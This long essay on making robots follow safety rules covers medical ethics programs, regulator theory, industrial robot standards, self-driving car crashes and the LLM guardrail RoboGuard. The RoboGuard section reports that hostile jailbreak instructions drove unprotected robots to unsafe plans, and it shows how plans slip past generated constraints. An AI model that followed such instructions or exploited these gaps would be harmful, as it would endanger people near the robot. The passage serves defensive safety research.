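The Andersons began with a dilemma that health workers often face. A patient refuses a recommended treatment, and the worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. They scored both options on three duties: to prevent harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. Each score ran from −2, for seriously violating a duty, to +2, for satisfying it as fully as possible. With these scores, the dilemma could take only 18 forms.

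They gave a learning program four of the 18 cases, with the answers they took to be the consensus among medical ethicists. They also reversed each answer to make four wrong examples. The program compared two options by subtracting one option's scores from the other's. For example, if trying again scored +1 for preventing harm and accepting the refusal scored −1, the difference was 2. The program started from the useless hypothesis that every option is better than every other, then added requirements for minimum differences until the hypothesis fitted all the right answers and none of the wrong ones.

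Under the resulting principle, the worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate the duty to prevent harm or severely violate the duty to do good. The principle matched the ethicists' answers in the other 14 cases. The test was small, but it was more complete than any test of a rule like "be kind to patients" could be, because it covered every case that the scoring system could express.

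The Andersons then put a version of the principle into a NAO, the small humanoid that the Bristol team also used. As they explain in Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, the robot could find a patient, bring the medication, talk to the patient and e-mail an overseer, typically a doctor. The overseer entered five facts for each medicine:

- when the patient should take it
- the most harm that missing it could do
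- how long that harm would take to occur
- the most good that taking it could do
- how long it would take to lose that benefit

The robot used these figures to update its scores as time passed. Suppose a doctor enters a maximum harm of 2, reached after eight hours. If the harm builds steadily, the robot puts it at 0.5 after two hours and 1 after four. It gives a reminder once reminding ranks above leaving the patient alone under its principle, and contacts the overseer once the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit. The robot would have much less reason to press the patient about a vitamin pill with a maximum harm of 0.

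The robot did not need to know what a medicine is, because the doctor had already used that knowledge to fill in the form. The Andersons see this as a reason to build ethical machines for particular jobs. They argue that ethicists agree far more readily about specific situations than about universal principles, and that a machine should not decide on its own where ethicists disagree.

The form also removed the hardest judgement in the original dilemma. To decide whether a refusal is fully autonomous, a health worker must ask whether the patient understands the illness, or is acting out of pain, pressure from relatives or an irrational fear. The robot assumes that its patient is a competent adult. If a patient refuses a pill because the last one caused a rash, none of the five figures will change, and the robot will go on treating the pill as beneficial. Its e-mail to the overseer may still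 resolve the problem, since a doctor can ask the patient why.

### Must a good regulator be a model?

A theorem by Conant and Ashby (1970) seems to count against narrow systems like these. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* proves that, under broad conditions, any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. A regulator is anything that responds to a system to control the outcome, such as a thermostat or a safety scanner. If a household robot regulates what happens to the guests, it might seem to need a model of guests, food and illness, which would amount to common sense.

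The proof does not support that conclusion. It assumes that the system can be in various states, each with a fixed probability, and that the state and the regulator's response together determine the outcome. It measures success by how predictable the outcomes are, using Shannon's entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here, p is the probability of each outcome, and the best regulator is the one with the lowest H. Suppose a person is within reach of a robot arm half the time. If the arm ignores people and hits anyone in reach, contact occurs half the time and H is 1 bit. If the arm stops whenever someone is close, contact never occurs and H is 0, the best possible score. An arm that chased people and hit them every time would also score 0.

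Several regulators may share the best score, so Conant and Ashby look for the simplest, one with no needless variation in its responses. They show that it always responds in the same way to the same state of the system. In this theorem, "being a model" means only that the regulator's responses follow from the system's states by a fixed mapping. The mapping can give the same response to many different states, so the model can be much less detailed than the abstract's word "isomorphic" suggests.

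The straight line that converts distance into speed is a mapping of this kind, so the factory scanner meets the theorem's requirement. A disconnected arm also meets it, because it never hits anyone and it uses the simplest possible mapping, which is to do nothing in every state.

The theorem also applies only to regulators that are both the best and the simplest. A robot with an acceptably low rate of violations may be neither, in which case the theorem implies nothing about what the robot contains.

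The same reasoning does lead to a more modest requirement. If two situations call for different responses, a successful regulator has to respond to some difference between them. A robot that may serve peanuts to most guests but not to one needs some way to distinguish that guest, which could be knowledge of allergies or a mark on a place card. *Every good regulator of a system must be a model* adds that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to regulate survival efficiently. An animal has to survive whatever turns up, so its models are much richer than a scanner's. The comparison with an animal would apply to a robot that had to prevent every kind of harm in a house, but not to one that only had to keep its arm away from people.

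Mick Ashby, in *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems* (2020), extends the theorem to ethics. He starts from the problem with the arm that hits everyone, which is that a regulator can be effective without being ethical. He argues that even effective regulation takes more than an internal model and a wide enough range of responses, and he lists nine requirements. The first six make a regulator effective, and the last three make it ethical. A factory cell with separation monitoring plausibly meets all nine.

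| Requirement | What meets it in the factory cell |
|---|---|
| A purpose, with clear priorities | Keep the moving arm away from people, then get the work done |
| Truth about the past and present | The scanner's distance reading |
| A variety of possible actions | Full speed, reduced speed and stopping |
| Predictable effects | The measured stopping distance |
| Intelligence to choose the best action | The straight line from distance to speed |
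| Influence over the system | The motors and brakes |
| Ethics, as rules with clear priorities | The minimum distance, which overrides the production schedule |
| Integrity of every part | Reliability requirements and protected settings |
| Transparency | Settings and a speed rule that an assessor can check |

Ashby also combines the first six into a formula that multiplies purpose, truth, predictability, intelligence and influence by the variety of actions that ethical rules permit. Because these quantities have no units, the formula is best read as a claim that a regulator needs all of them.

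But the list does not specify how much truth or prediction a regulator needs, which depends on the system and the purpose that people choose. Common sense can provide truth and prediction, but so can a distance sensor with a known braking time. Neither theorem shows that a robot needs common sense when the sensor and braking time are enough for its task.

### What a measurement leaves out

A robot can obey a rule to keep 1.09 metres from everyone and still put out a bowl of peanuts that an allergic guest then eats. Engineers chose distance as a proxy for one kind of harm, being struck by a moving arm. As a rule for preventing harm in general, it is under-inclusive in Schauer's sense, because it leaves out harms it should cover.

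The ISO standard explicitly excludes hazards from processing materials such as food, and from handling loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as acids or molten metal. The people responsible for a robot have to deal with those hazards by other means.

Designers can add more measurements, and in many cases they should. A thermometer in the gripper could prevent a robot from serving scalding tea, without the robot knowing anything about skin. But each new measurement also stands in for something that people care about, and leaves some of it out:

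| What people want | What the robot could measure | A case that escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets hit | Distance to the nearest object | The gripper drops a heavy part, which rolls into someone |
| Nobody gets scalded | Temperature of the drink | The tea is cool enough for an adult but not for a toddler |
| The patient gets needed medicine without nagging | Hours since the dose was due, with the doctor's figures | The medicine is what is making the patient ill |
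| No guest eats food that harms them | Ingredient label against allergy card | A neighbour brings an unlabelled cake |

People can close any gap on this list once they have thought of it. For example, the doctor's form could have a box for side effects, and the robot could refuse to serve unlabelled food. Refusing unlabelled food would be quite a good rule in a hospital kitchen, where almost everything has a label, but it would stop the robot from serving most of the food at a family dinner.

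A rule based on a measurement works best where the harm has few causes and all of them change what is measured. An arm can strike a person only by closing the distance between them, so a distance rule covers every way that harm can happen, including ways nobody thought of. But food can harm a guest through an allergy, a bone, a medicine that reacts with grapefruit or a dish that has stood too long in the sun, and no single sensor reading changes in all these cases.

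### Keeping the setting controlled

The 1.09-metre figure is also correct only if its assumptions hold. If someone ran towards the arm at 3 metres per second, they would cover 1.2 metres in the 0.4 seconds the arm takes to react and stop, and the required distance would be 1.65 metres. The scanner would still detect the runner and the brakes would work, but the arm might not stop in time.

Factories can rule out most runners. The ISO standard covers industrial environments, which it defines as workplaces where the public has little or no access and the people allowed in are working adults. It does not apply to household products, service robots in public places or health care. It also excludes the hazards of mounting an arm on a mobile base, so a robot that carries bowls around a house falls outside the standard for more than one reason.

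The new edition no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". Hartmann and colleagues explain that, under the standard, only a whole application can be collaborative, including the robot's program, the workpiece and the surrounding machinery. The same arm running the same software could be safe around people when it packs sponges and unsafe when it packs knives.

People therefore have to assess each installation in advance and supply the common sense themselves, as they did in the canteen with labelled trays. The integrator, the company that installs the robot, must consider how people will use the cell and how they might foreseeably misuse it. The 2011 edition listed ten basic tasks for this assessment, and the 2025 edition lists 22, from commissioning to disposal. A good assessor will realise that a tired worker may reach over a barrier for a dropped screw, and will call for a wider margin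 or a higher barrier. The robot then doesn't need to understand why someone might reach over.

Such preparation takes a lot of work. Bajrami and colleagues cite a survey of German integrators in which 43.8% of the reported problems with introducing these robots related directly to the risk assessment, which the integrators found slow and largely subjective. This work also makes the rules harder to change. An engineer could edit a safety distance in minutes, but any change to an approved cell requires a new assessment. The companies in the camera study were reluctant to change a safety design that had already passed, even when the change would probably increase output.

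Some changes in the setting are easy to measure. A switch on a gate can stop the robot when somebody opens it, and a badge reader can check that everyone who enters has had training. These devices extend the approach a little, because the robot can detect that certain assumptions have failed without knowing why they matter. But they detect only the changes that someone expected. If a factory holds a family day and leaves a robot running for the visitors, the scanner will treat a running child as an object approaching at walking speed.

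A factory has a safety engineer who can hear about the family day and switch the robot off beforehand. In a home, children visit without notice, guests bring food, and people move the furniture. Either the owner or the robot would have to keep noticing which of these changes affect the rules.

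## What has happened when a self-driving car had a suitable rule but misread the scene?

In several well-documented incidents, a self-driving car had a suitable rule but still hurt someone or broke the law because its software had the wrong facts. Self-driving cars have to apply their rules in situations their designers did not plan, because nobody can vet the people on a public road as a factory vets its workers. These cars have the longest public record of any robots that face such situations, since US agencies investigate their failures and publish detailed accounts.

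The table separates the rule, the car's belief (what its world model contained) and the fact.

| Incident | Rule | Belief | Fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Avoid anything whose predicted path crosses the car's | An object was standing still or moving along the next lane | A woman was walking across the road with a bicycle |
| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | Pull out of traffic after some collisions, and stay still after others | Something had hit the side of the car | A woman was under the car |
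| Waymo, autumn 2025 | Stay stopped for a school bus with its signals on | The car was in the bus's way | The bus had stopped for children |
| Waymo, Austin, January 2026 | The same rule | The bus had no active signals | Its red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out |

Engineers had mostly built these rules into the driving software, so the cases cannot show whether an external rule base would have done better or worse. They are still relevant to the problem of recognition, because a separate rule layer that relied on the same world model would have received the same false information about the scene.

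### Uber in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software tracked her until the car hit her but never correctly predicted her path.

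The software first assigned an object to a class, such as "vehicle" or "bicycle", which usually had a typical goal. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally continue along that lane. The software then predicted the object's path by combining this goal with the object's previous positions. If the class changed, the software ignored all the positions it had recorded under the old class. An object in the class "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as standing still.

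| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane and standing still, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
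| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and directly in its way |

Herzberg's successive positions formed a line across the road, but the software kept discarding the earlier ones. The label "bicycle" was partly right, but it led to a wrong prediction because people usually ride bicycles along a lane, and she was pushing hers across one.

The car had room to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was about 74 metres from the point of impact and travelling at just under 45 miles per hour. Even with Uber's limits on how hard the software could brake and how quickly it could increase the braking, stopping from that speed takes about 42 metres.

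The software also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Fortune (2019) quotes an NTSB finding that the design had no "consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". According to the final report, the software might still have predicted a crossing from a person's measured speed if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, which it never did with Herzberg. Crossing there was against Arizona law, so the software's assumptions matched the traffic code more closely than people's actual behaviour.

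I think the table supports a simpler explanation than a failure of common sense, even though any experienced driver knows that people cross where they shouldn't. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it, and that change requires no knowledge of pedestrians. Software that checked only whether something was moving towards the car's lane, as a factory scanner checks only whether something is near, could have started braking without identifying the object.

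Uber had also programmed the car, when it detected an emergency, to wait one second before braking in case the hazard was not real. In Tempe the wait began 1.2 seconds before impact. By the time it ended, full braking could no longer prevent the collision, and in that situation the software was designed only to give an alert and slow the car gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to handle emergencies, but she was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The misreading was therefore one of several causes, and everyone involved expected the test system to make mistakes.

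### Cruise in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman crossing a San Francisco street stopped in the crosswalk because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver in a Nissan hit her and threw her in front of a driverless car in the next lane. The driverless car belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that later hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out what had gone wrong. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) assembles a timeline from Exponent's analysis and a law firm's companion report.

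The Cruise car's software had been tracking the woman for more than half a minute and was also tracking the Nissan. Nearly five seconds before the Cruise car hit her, the software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility. Dennett's robot R1 made the same kind of mistake about the bomb on its wagon.

About a second after the Nissan struck the pedestrian, the self-driving car's software lost track of her. From then on it classified her as a pedestrian only intermittently. She entered the car's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, when immediate braking would still have avoided her. The software commanded braking half a second later, in response to an obstacle it had not identified, and the car hit her at 18.6 miles per hour.

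The car then ran over her and stopped with her underneath. Its software had a sensible policy of staying put after some kinds of collision and pulling out of traffic after others. Engineers call the stable stop at the end of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition", although Koopman notes that the risk is not necessarily the lowest possible. The collision detector had recorded the collision as a side impact, so about a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car set off towards the kerb. It dragged the woman about six metres, at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

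Carrier Management (2024) reports that Exponent found errors in the car's identification of where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car was. If the car had located the woman correctly, the other two errors would have been much less dangerous.

A camera on the car's left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. A front wheel spun because her body was resisting the car's movement. The software treated the wheel slip as a fault in the car's ability to move and eventually stopped the car. If the wheel had not slipped, the car might have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

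Exponent found no hardware or software that had broken or departed from its design. It also accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

Of the three companies' cases, this one best supports the view that rules need common sense. A person who was in front of the car a second ago still exists after the tracking software loses her, and if the car has just hit something, she may be under it. A designer could avoid most of that reasoning with a cruder rule that keeps the car still, after any collision that might have involved a person, until a human has looked. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but by then it was already moving.

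Under the cruder rule, a stationary car can block a street or an ambulance. San Francisco officials had already complained about Cruise cars obstructing traffic and emergency crews. In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, the company admitted that a car might pull over "instead of remaining stationary" after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground.

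Koopman also describes a possible violation that did not result from misreading the scene. California requires drivers to take care around a pedestrian in a crosswalk, including by reducing speed. The Cruise car recognised that the woman was in a crosswalk and correctly predicted that she would be out of the way before it arrived, so it sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour while she was still crossing its lane. Koopman reads this behaviour as inconsistent with the law.

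### Waymo and the school buses

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop arm when children are getting on or off, and other drivers must stop and stay stopped. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove round it. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened the first federal investigation, describes the car passing in front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and then along its other side past the extended stop arm.

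Another reasonable rule for Waymo's cars was not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), software released on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car correctly waiting for a school bus sometimes determined that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road. The car had recognised the bus well enough to stop for it, but mispredicted what the bus would do next.

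Waymo's remedy gave staying stopped for a school bus a higher priority than getting out of another vehicle's way. This is a good way to repair a rule because it protects the children even when the car misjudges the bus driver's intentions. Waymo installed the update on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed a recall in December. It knew of 12 citations connected with the behaviour and no collisions.

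The violations continued. Shortly after the update, the school district in Austin, Texas, wrote to Waymo that its cars had illegally passed the district's buses 19 times since the school year began. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* reports that five of these came after Waymo's reassuring letter of 5 November. By mid-January the total was 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, and the district again asked the company to keep its cars off the road when buses were running.

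At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. The NTSB gives a preliminary account of it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was loading children. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

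That question repeats, almost word for word, the condition under which the rule applies. The car stopped when its reading of the scene was uncertain and sent the right question to a person, as researchers recommend, but the person gave the wrong answer. The November update could not help, because ranking one rule above another makes no difference if the car's software treats the higher rule as inapplicable. The NTSB has not yet explained why the assistant gave that answer. A remote worker with only a video feed and a few seconds may be less able to judge a scene than a driver on the spot, but the drivers of five other vehicles, none of them Waymo's, also passed the bus while it was stopped.

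NHTSA and the NTSB are still investigating. In November 2026 NHTSA began a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether Waymo's software update was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. NHTSA has not concluded that the update failed. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

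Most incidents came after the fix, but the fix may still have made them less frequent, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months. If cars had passed ten buses a month in those two months, and four a month during the next six months of school, there would have been 20 incidents before the update and 24 after it, even though the monthly number had fallen by 60%. The cause of the later incidents matters more than their share of the total, and NHTSA is now trying to establish it.

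Comparing Waymo with human drivers is also difficult. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that, according to an Austin school police official, about 98% of the people cited for passing a bus in the autumn term did not receive a second citation. Waymo plainly did worse than that. But one person drives one car and may meet a stopped school bus a few times a week, whereas Waymo's software drives a whole fleet. A fair comparison would use violations per encounter with a stopped bus, and nobody has published the number of encounters needed to calculate that rate.

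### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Investigators wrote about these incidents because something had gone wrong, so their accounts cannot show how often self-driving cars misread a scene. Crash statistics also cover uneventful journeys, and they are strongly in Waymo's favour.

The best independent figures come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles in four cities between 2021 and 2024. Companies must report even scrapes that most people would never mention to the police, so the researchers counted only crashes that a person would typically have reported. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these, or 1.28 per million miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the human rate as 4.06, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower. Waymo's rate of crashes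 with injuries was 81% lower than the human rate.

Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little, its crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

Waymo's own more recent figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo has an interest in the result, but it uses legally required crash reports and lists them so that others can check the count. Its method also has peer-reviewed support. *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a comparison of crash types, describes an earlier study by Kusano and colleagues that covered 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

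The pedestrian figure is the most relevant to Tempe. Waymo's cars were in seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, while human drivers would have been in about 93 over the same distance. Part of the difference may come from cautious speeds and the absence of drivers distracted by phones. But cars that regularly misread people as Uber's did could hardly have had so few of these crashes. These figures are not evidence that the cars have human-like common sense, or that they needed it to outperform people on this measure.

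Crash rates are a poor measure of whether a car follows its rules. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus behaviour in its recall, so those violations did not raise its crash rate. A car could pass a stopped bus every week and keep an excellent crash record until a child stepped out in front of it. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, and that catastrophic crashes are too rare for the data to show much about them.

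Waymo can also withdraw its cars from conditions they handle badly. In 2026 it issued one recall because cars might slow down and then drive into standing water. While it worked on a permanent remedy, it tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps, according to NHTSA. It issued another recall because cars might enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed, and it restricted freeway driving while it worked on that remedy, according to a second NHTSA notice. A household robot's manufacturer would find this harder, because difficult situations would arise in the rooms where the owner wanted the robot to work.

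## How can a language model fit written rules to the scene a robot sees?

A language model can take a general rule and a description of the robot's surroundings and write out what the rule forbids there. For example, if someone is standing in the kitchen, "do not harm anyone" might become "do not drive into the kitchen". Ordinary software can then check the robot's plans against these specific rules. In earlier rule layers, programmers did this work themselves by telling the robot where a hole was or which table was dangerous.

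*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) describes a rule layer of this kind called RoboGuard. RoboGuard protects people from robots whose controller also uses a language model, which turns a person's request into a list of commands.

### From general rules to forbidden commands

RoboGuard works in five steps:

1. Before the robot starts work, people write the rules. The main tests used three: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. People also list the robot's commands, such as "goto", which drives it to a named place.
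2. As the robot moves around, its mapping software builds a semantic graph, which serves as its world model. The graph contains places and objects. A link between two places means that the robot can drive from one to the other, and a link between an object and a place means that it can reach the object from there.
3. A language model receives the rules, the commands and the graph, all as text. It works through the rules one at a time and writes constraints on the robot's commands, with a reason for each.
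4. Software joins the constraints into a single formula and converts it into an automaton, a machine that moves between a few states as it reads a list of commands.
5. The software runs the controller's plan through the automaton. If the plan passes, the robot carries it out. If not, RoboGuard substitutes a plan that satisfies the constraints.

The model that writes the constraints in step 3 never receives the user's request, so a request that leads the controller to propose something dangerous can't directly influence the constraints.

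Besides the three rules, people give the constraint-writing model advice on how to apply them. They warn it that a collision could cause damage, give it a formula for rules about blocking a place, and ask it for enough constraints without being "too conservative". These are the further rules Kant described, and the model still has to judge which things in the graph they apply to.

### A rule in two rooms

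RoboGuard's constraints use linear temporal logic, a notation for what must be true over a sequence of steps. The appendix to Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo (2025), in *LogicGuard*, lists its four main operators: G for "always", F for "eventually", X for "at the next step" and U for "until". An exclamation mark means "not", and an arrow means "if … then". The formula

G(!goto(kitchen))

therefore means that at every step, the robot's command is something other than "go to the kitchen".

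Suppose a flat has only a kitchen and a study, and the robot's only command is "goto". The robot has two possible actions, goto(kitchen) and goto(study). The graph shows a person in the kitchen, so the language model turns the rule against harming people into the formula above. The automaton for this formula has two states, "allowed" and "violated". It starts in "allowed", switches to "violated" if it reads goto(kitchen), and then stays there.

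The user asks the robot to look in both rooms, and the controller proposes to visit the study first:

| Command | State of the automaton afterwards |
|---|---|
| None yet | Allowed |
| goto(study) | Allowed |
| goto(kitchen) | Violated |

The plan ends in "violated", so RoboGuard rejects it. Ravichandran and colleagues aim to keep as much of the user's plan as possible, but their published algorithm replaces the whole plan when it rejects one. The replacement only has to satisfy the constraint, so it could drop the harmless trip to the study and leave the robot where it is.

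### What the theorem guarantees

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard's output always satisfies the generated constraints, whatever plan the controller proposes. If the model writes constraints φ₁ to φₙ, the guarantee is:

for every proposed plan p, the final plan satisfies φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ

The symbol ∧ means "and". The theorem gives a useful guarantee, because the automaton reads only commands, so clever wording in the user's request can't change how it treats them. But the theorem takes the constraints as given. If the model writes no constraint about the kitchen, a plan to drive into the person there will pass, and the theorem will still be true. As the paper acknowledges, safety depends on whether the constraints match what the designer means by safety.

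Even a sensible constraint can fail to capture what the designer meant. The robot in the tests also had an "inspect" command, which makes it drive to an object and examine it. If there is a kettle in the kitchen, the plan inspect(kettle) takes the robot into the kitchen without using the command goto(kitchen), so the plan satisfies the formula but defeats its purpose. In Briggs's thought experiment, the order to "go straight" bypassed the rule about the red tower in much the same way. The model could also forbid inspect(kettle), but it would need a similar constraint for every object in the kitchen.

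One of the published constraints has a similar gap. To stop the robot from blocking a doorway, the model wrote:

G(goto(doorway_1) -> F(!goto(doorway_1)))

The stated reason was that a robot that goes to the doorway must leave immediately. But the formula requires only that the robot eventually have a command other than going to the doorway, so the robot could drive there, answer a question and remain in the way without violating it.

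The language model can also make a plain mistake in translation. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports that current models translate many written requirements well, but that they often got "if … then" the wrong way round in one of the test requirements. Applied to the rule about knives, the correct and reversed formulas would be:

| Formula | Meaning |
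|---|---|
| G(holding(knife) -> !touch(person)) | If the robot is holding a knife, it must not touch anyone |
| G(!touch(person) -> holding(knife)) | If the robot is not touching anyone, it must be holding a knife |

*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) breaks the translation of written rules into questions with a fixed set of possible answers, so that a robot with limited computing power can do it without generating free text. That should prevent badly formed formulas, but a wrong answer could still produce a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning, and an automaton would enforce it. Designers can look for such errors separately from errors in planning and execution. *SENTINEL* (2025) uses temporal logic to test how robot software interprets a safety requirement, how it plans and how it carries out the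 plan.

### How RoboGuard performed

The main tests covered seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including blocking an emergency exit, entering a keep-out zone and driving into a person. Ravichandran and colleagues wrote ten versions of the request for each behaviour and tried all 70 in three types of simulated environment, for 210 trials per attack method. They concentrated on hostile instructions designed to get past the controller's own safety training, because these made an unprotected robot misbehave most reliably.

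With the most effective of these instructions, the unprotected robot carried out unsafe plans in 92.3% of trials. RoboGuard cut this to 2.3%, or about five trials in 210. The rate rose to 5.2% when the attacker could see the graph and the generated constraints. The robot completed all its safe tasks with and without RoboGuard.

The researchers then tried 35 harmful requests on a real wheeled robot. When the requests used hostile wording, the robot carried out all 35 without RoboGuard and none with it. This is encouraging, but a system that failed 2.3% of the time, as in the simulation, would still complete 35 independent trials without a failure about 44% of the time.

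The perfect score on safe tasks also calls for some caution, because none of the ten indoor tasks required the robot to approach a person. They were errands such as inspecting a plant, counting chairs and finding a lost computer. In one published example, the generated constraints barred the robot from every place where the graph showed someone. That would prevent collisions, but the robot would also be unable to bring anyone a glass of water.

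A designer can relax such restrictions by changing the rules. In another test, the researchers gave the robot a disaster-response role, kept the rule about hazardous areas, and replaced the rules about privacy and harm with one against obstructing first responders. The robot completed all its safe tasks, which now included assessing injured people. Across this setting and a construction site with its own rules, only one unsafe plan got through. This is good evidence that people can adapt the system by editing a few sentences. But the researchers let the robot approach the injured by removing the rule against harming people, which is a crude way to permit first aid.

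RoboGuard also depends on the language model reasoning step by step before it writes constraints. In a separate test limited to office-building scenes, unsafe plans got through in 4.3% of trials with this reasoning and 12.8% without it. Both versions used the same automaton, so the additional failures came from missing or incorrect constraints.

Other researchers have found higher failure rates. In *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, RoboGuard let through 4 of the 70 attacks in its own benchmark and 9 of 97 longer instructions, most of which mixed harmless and harmful steps. In every case, a harmful plan passed because of a wrong formula. One instruction asked the robot to put an oven mitt on the counter and leave the oven running with its door open. The model wrote G(!switchoff(oven)), which forbids the robot to turn the oven off.

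RoboGuard handled only 16 of the 97 longer instructions correctly, meaning that the robot completed the harmless steps and left out the harmful ones. This was partly because RoboGuard accepts or rejects a plan as a whole. The researchers' own system, which splits an instruction into parts and uses language models to check each part and the resulting plan, handled 81 correctly.

In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) report a much worse result. In their tests, RoboGuard accepted 39 of 100 unsafe commands and blocked 21 of 83 safe ones. However, they describe its constraints as "pre-authored", while the original system writes new ones for each scene. If they tested it with a fixed set, they left out the step meant to fit the rules to the scene.

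Their test still shows a weakness in the original design. One command was to bring a bottle from the fridge to someone in the bedroom, but it didn't specify what the bottle contained. RoboGuard's rule layer can accept or replace a plan, but it cannot ask for clarification. Obi and colleagues built a competing system, SafeGate, that can also refer a command to a person. It accepted none of the 100 unsafe commands and 77 of the 83 safe ones, but it referred only 28.3% of the commands the researchers had classed as ambiguous.

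### The hammer and the missing person

A language model may contain the information that a hammer can injure someone but fail to use it reliably when writing the constraints a situation requires. Some of the RoboGuard tests asked the robot to find an object that could serve as a weapon. According to Ravichandran and colleagues, missed constraints resulted from complicated timing or from subtle meanings, such as a hammer being a potential weapon as well as a tool. The model did recognize this in two of their published examples, where it classified a hammer as potentially harmful and forbade the robot to inspect it.

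A different failure can occur when the world model is incomplete. In one test, the real robot was told to find a person and collide with them. The graph was empty at first, so RoboGuard wrote no constraints and let the robot explore. After the mapping software added a person to the graph, RoboGuard wrote a constraint that kept the robot away from them.

Letting the robot explore was reasonable, since a robot that could not enter an unmapped room would be of little use. But RoboGuard could protect the person only after the mapping software had detected them. The software might miss someone asleep under a blanket, or record only the blanket. Ravichandran and colleagues state that RoboGuard requires an accurate world model and that a badly compromised one would cause safety failures. Uber's software in Tempe had such a compromised model, which recorded a woman on foot as a vehicle.

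*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents CORE, a later system by some of the same researchers that works directly from camera images. A model that handles both images and text looks for signs of danger and describes each dangerous area with one of a few spatial terms, for example as the area around a wet-floor sign or the gap between two traffic cones. Other software finds those objects in the image, marks safe and unsafe ground on a map, and adjusts the robot's movement to keep it out of the unsafe parts.

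CORE prevented the robot from entering unsafe areas in 93.3% of simulated tasks where its ordinary controller would have driven it into one. A version that wrote its constraints before entering the scene did so in only 16.6%. Both versions started with general safety guidance, so most of the benefit came from fitting that guidance to what the camera showed.

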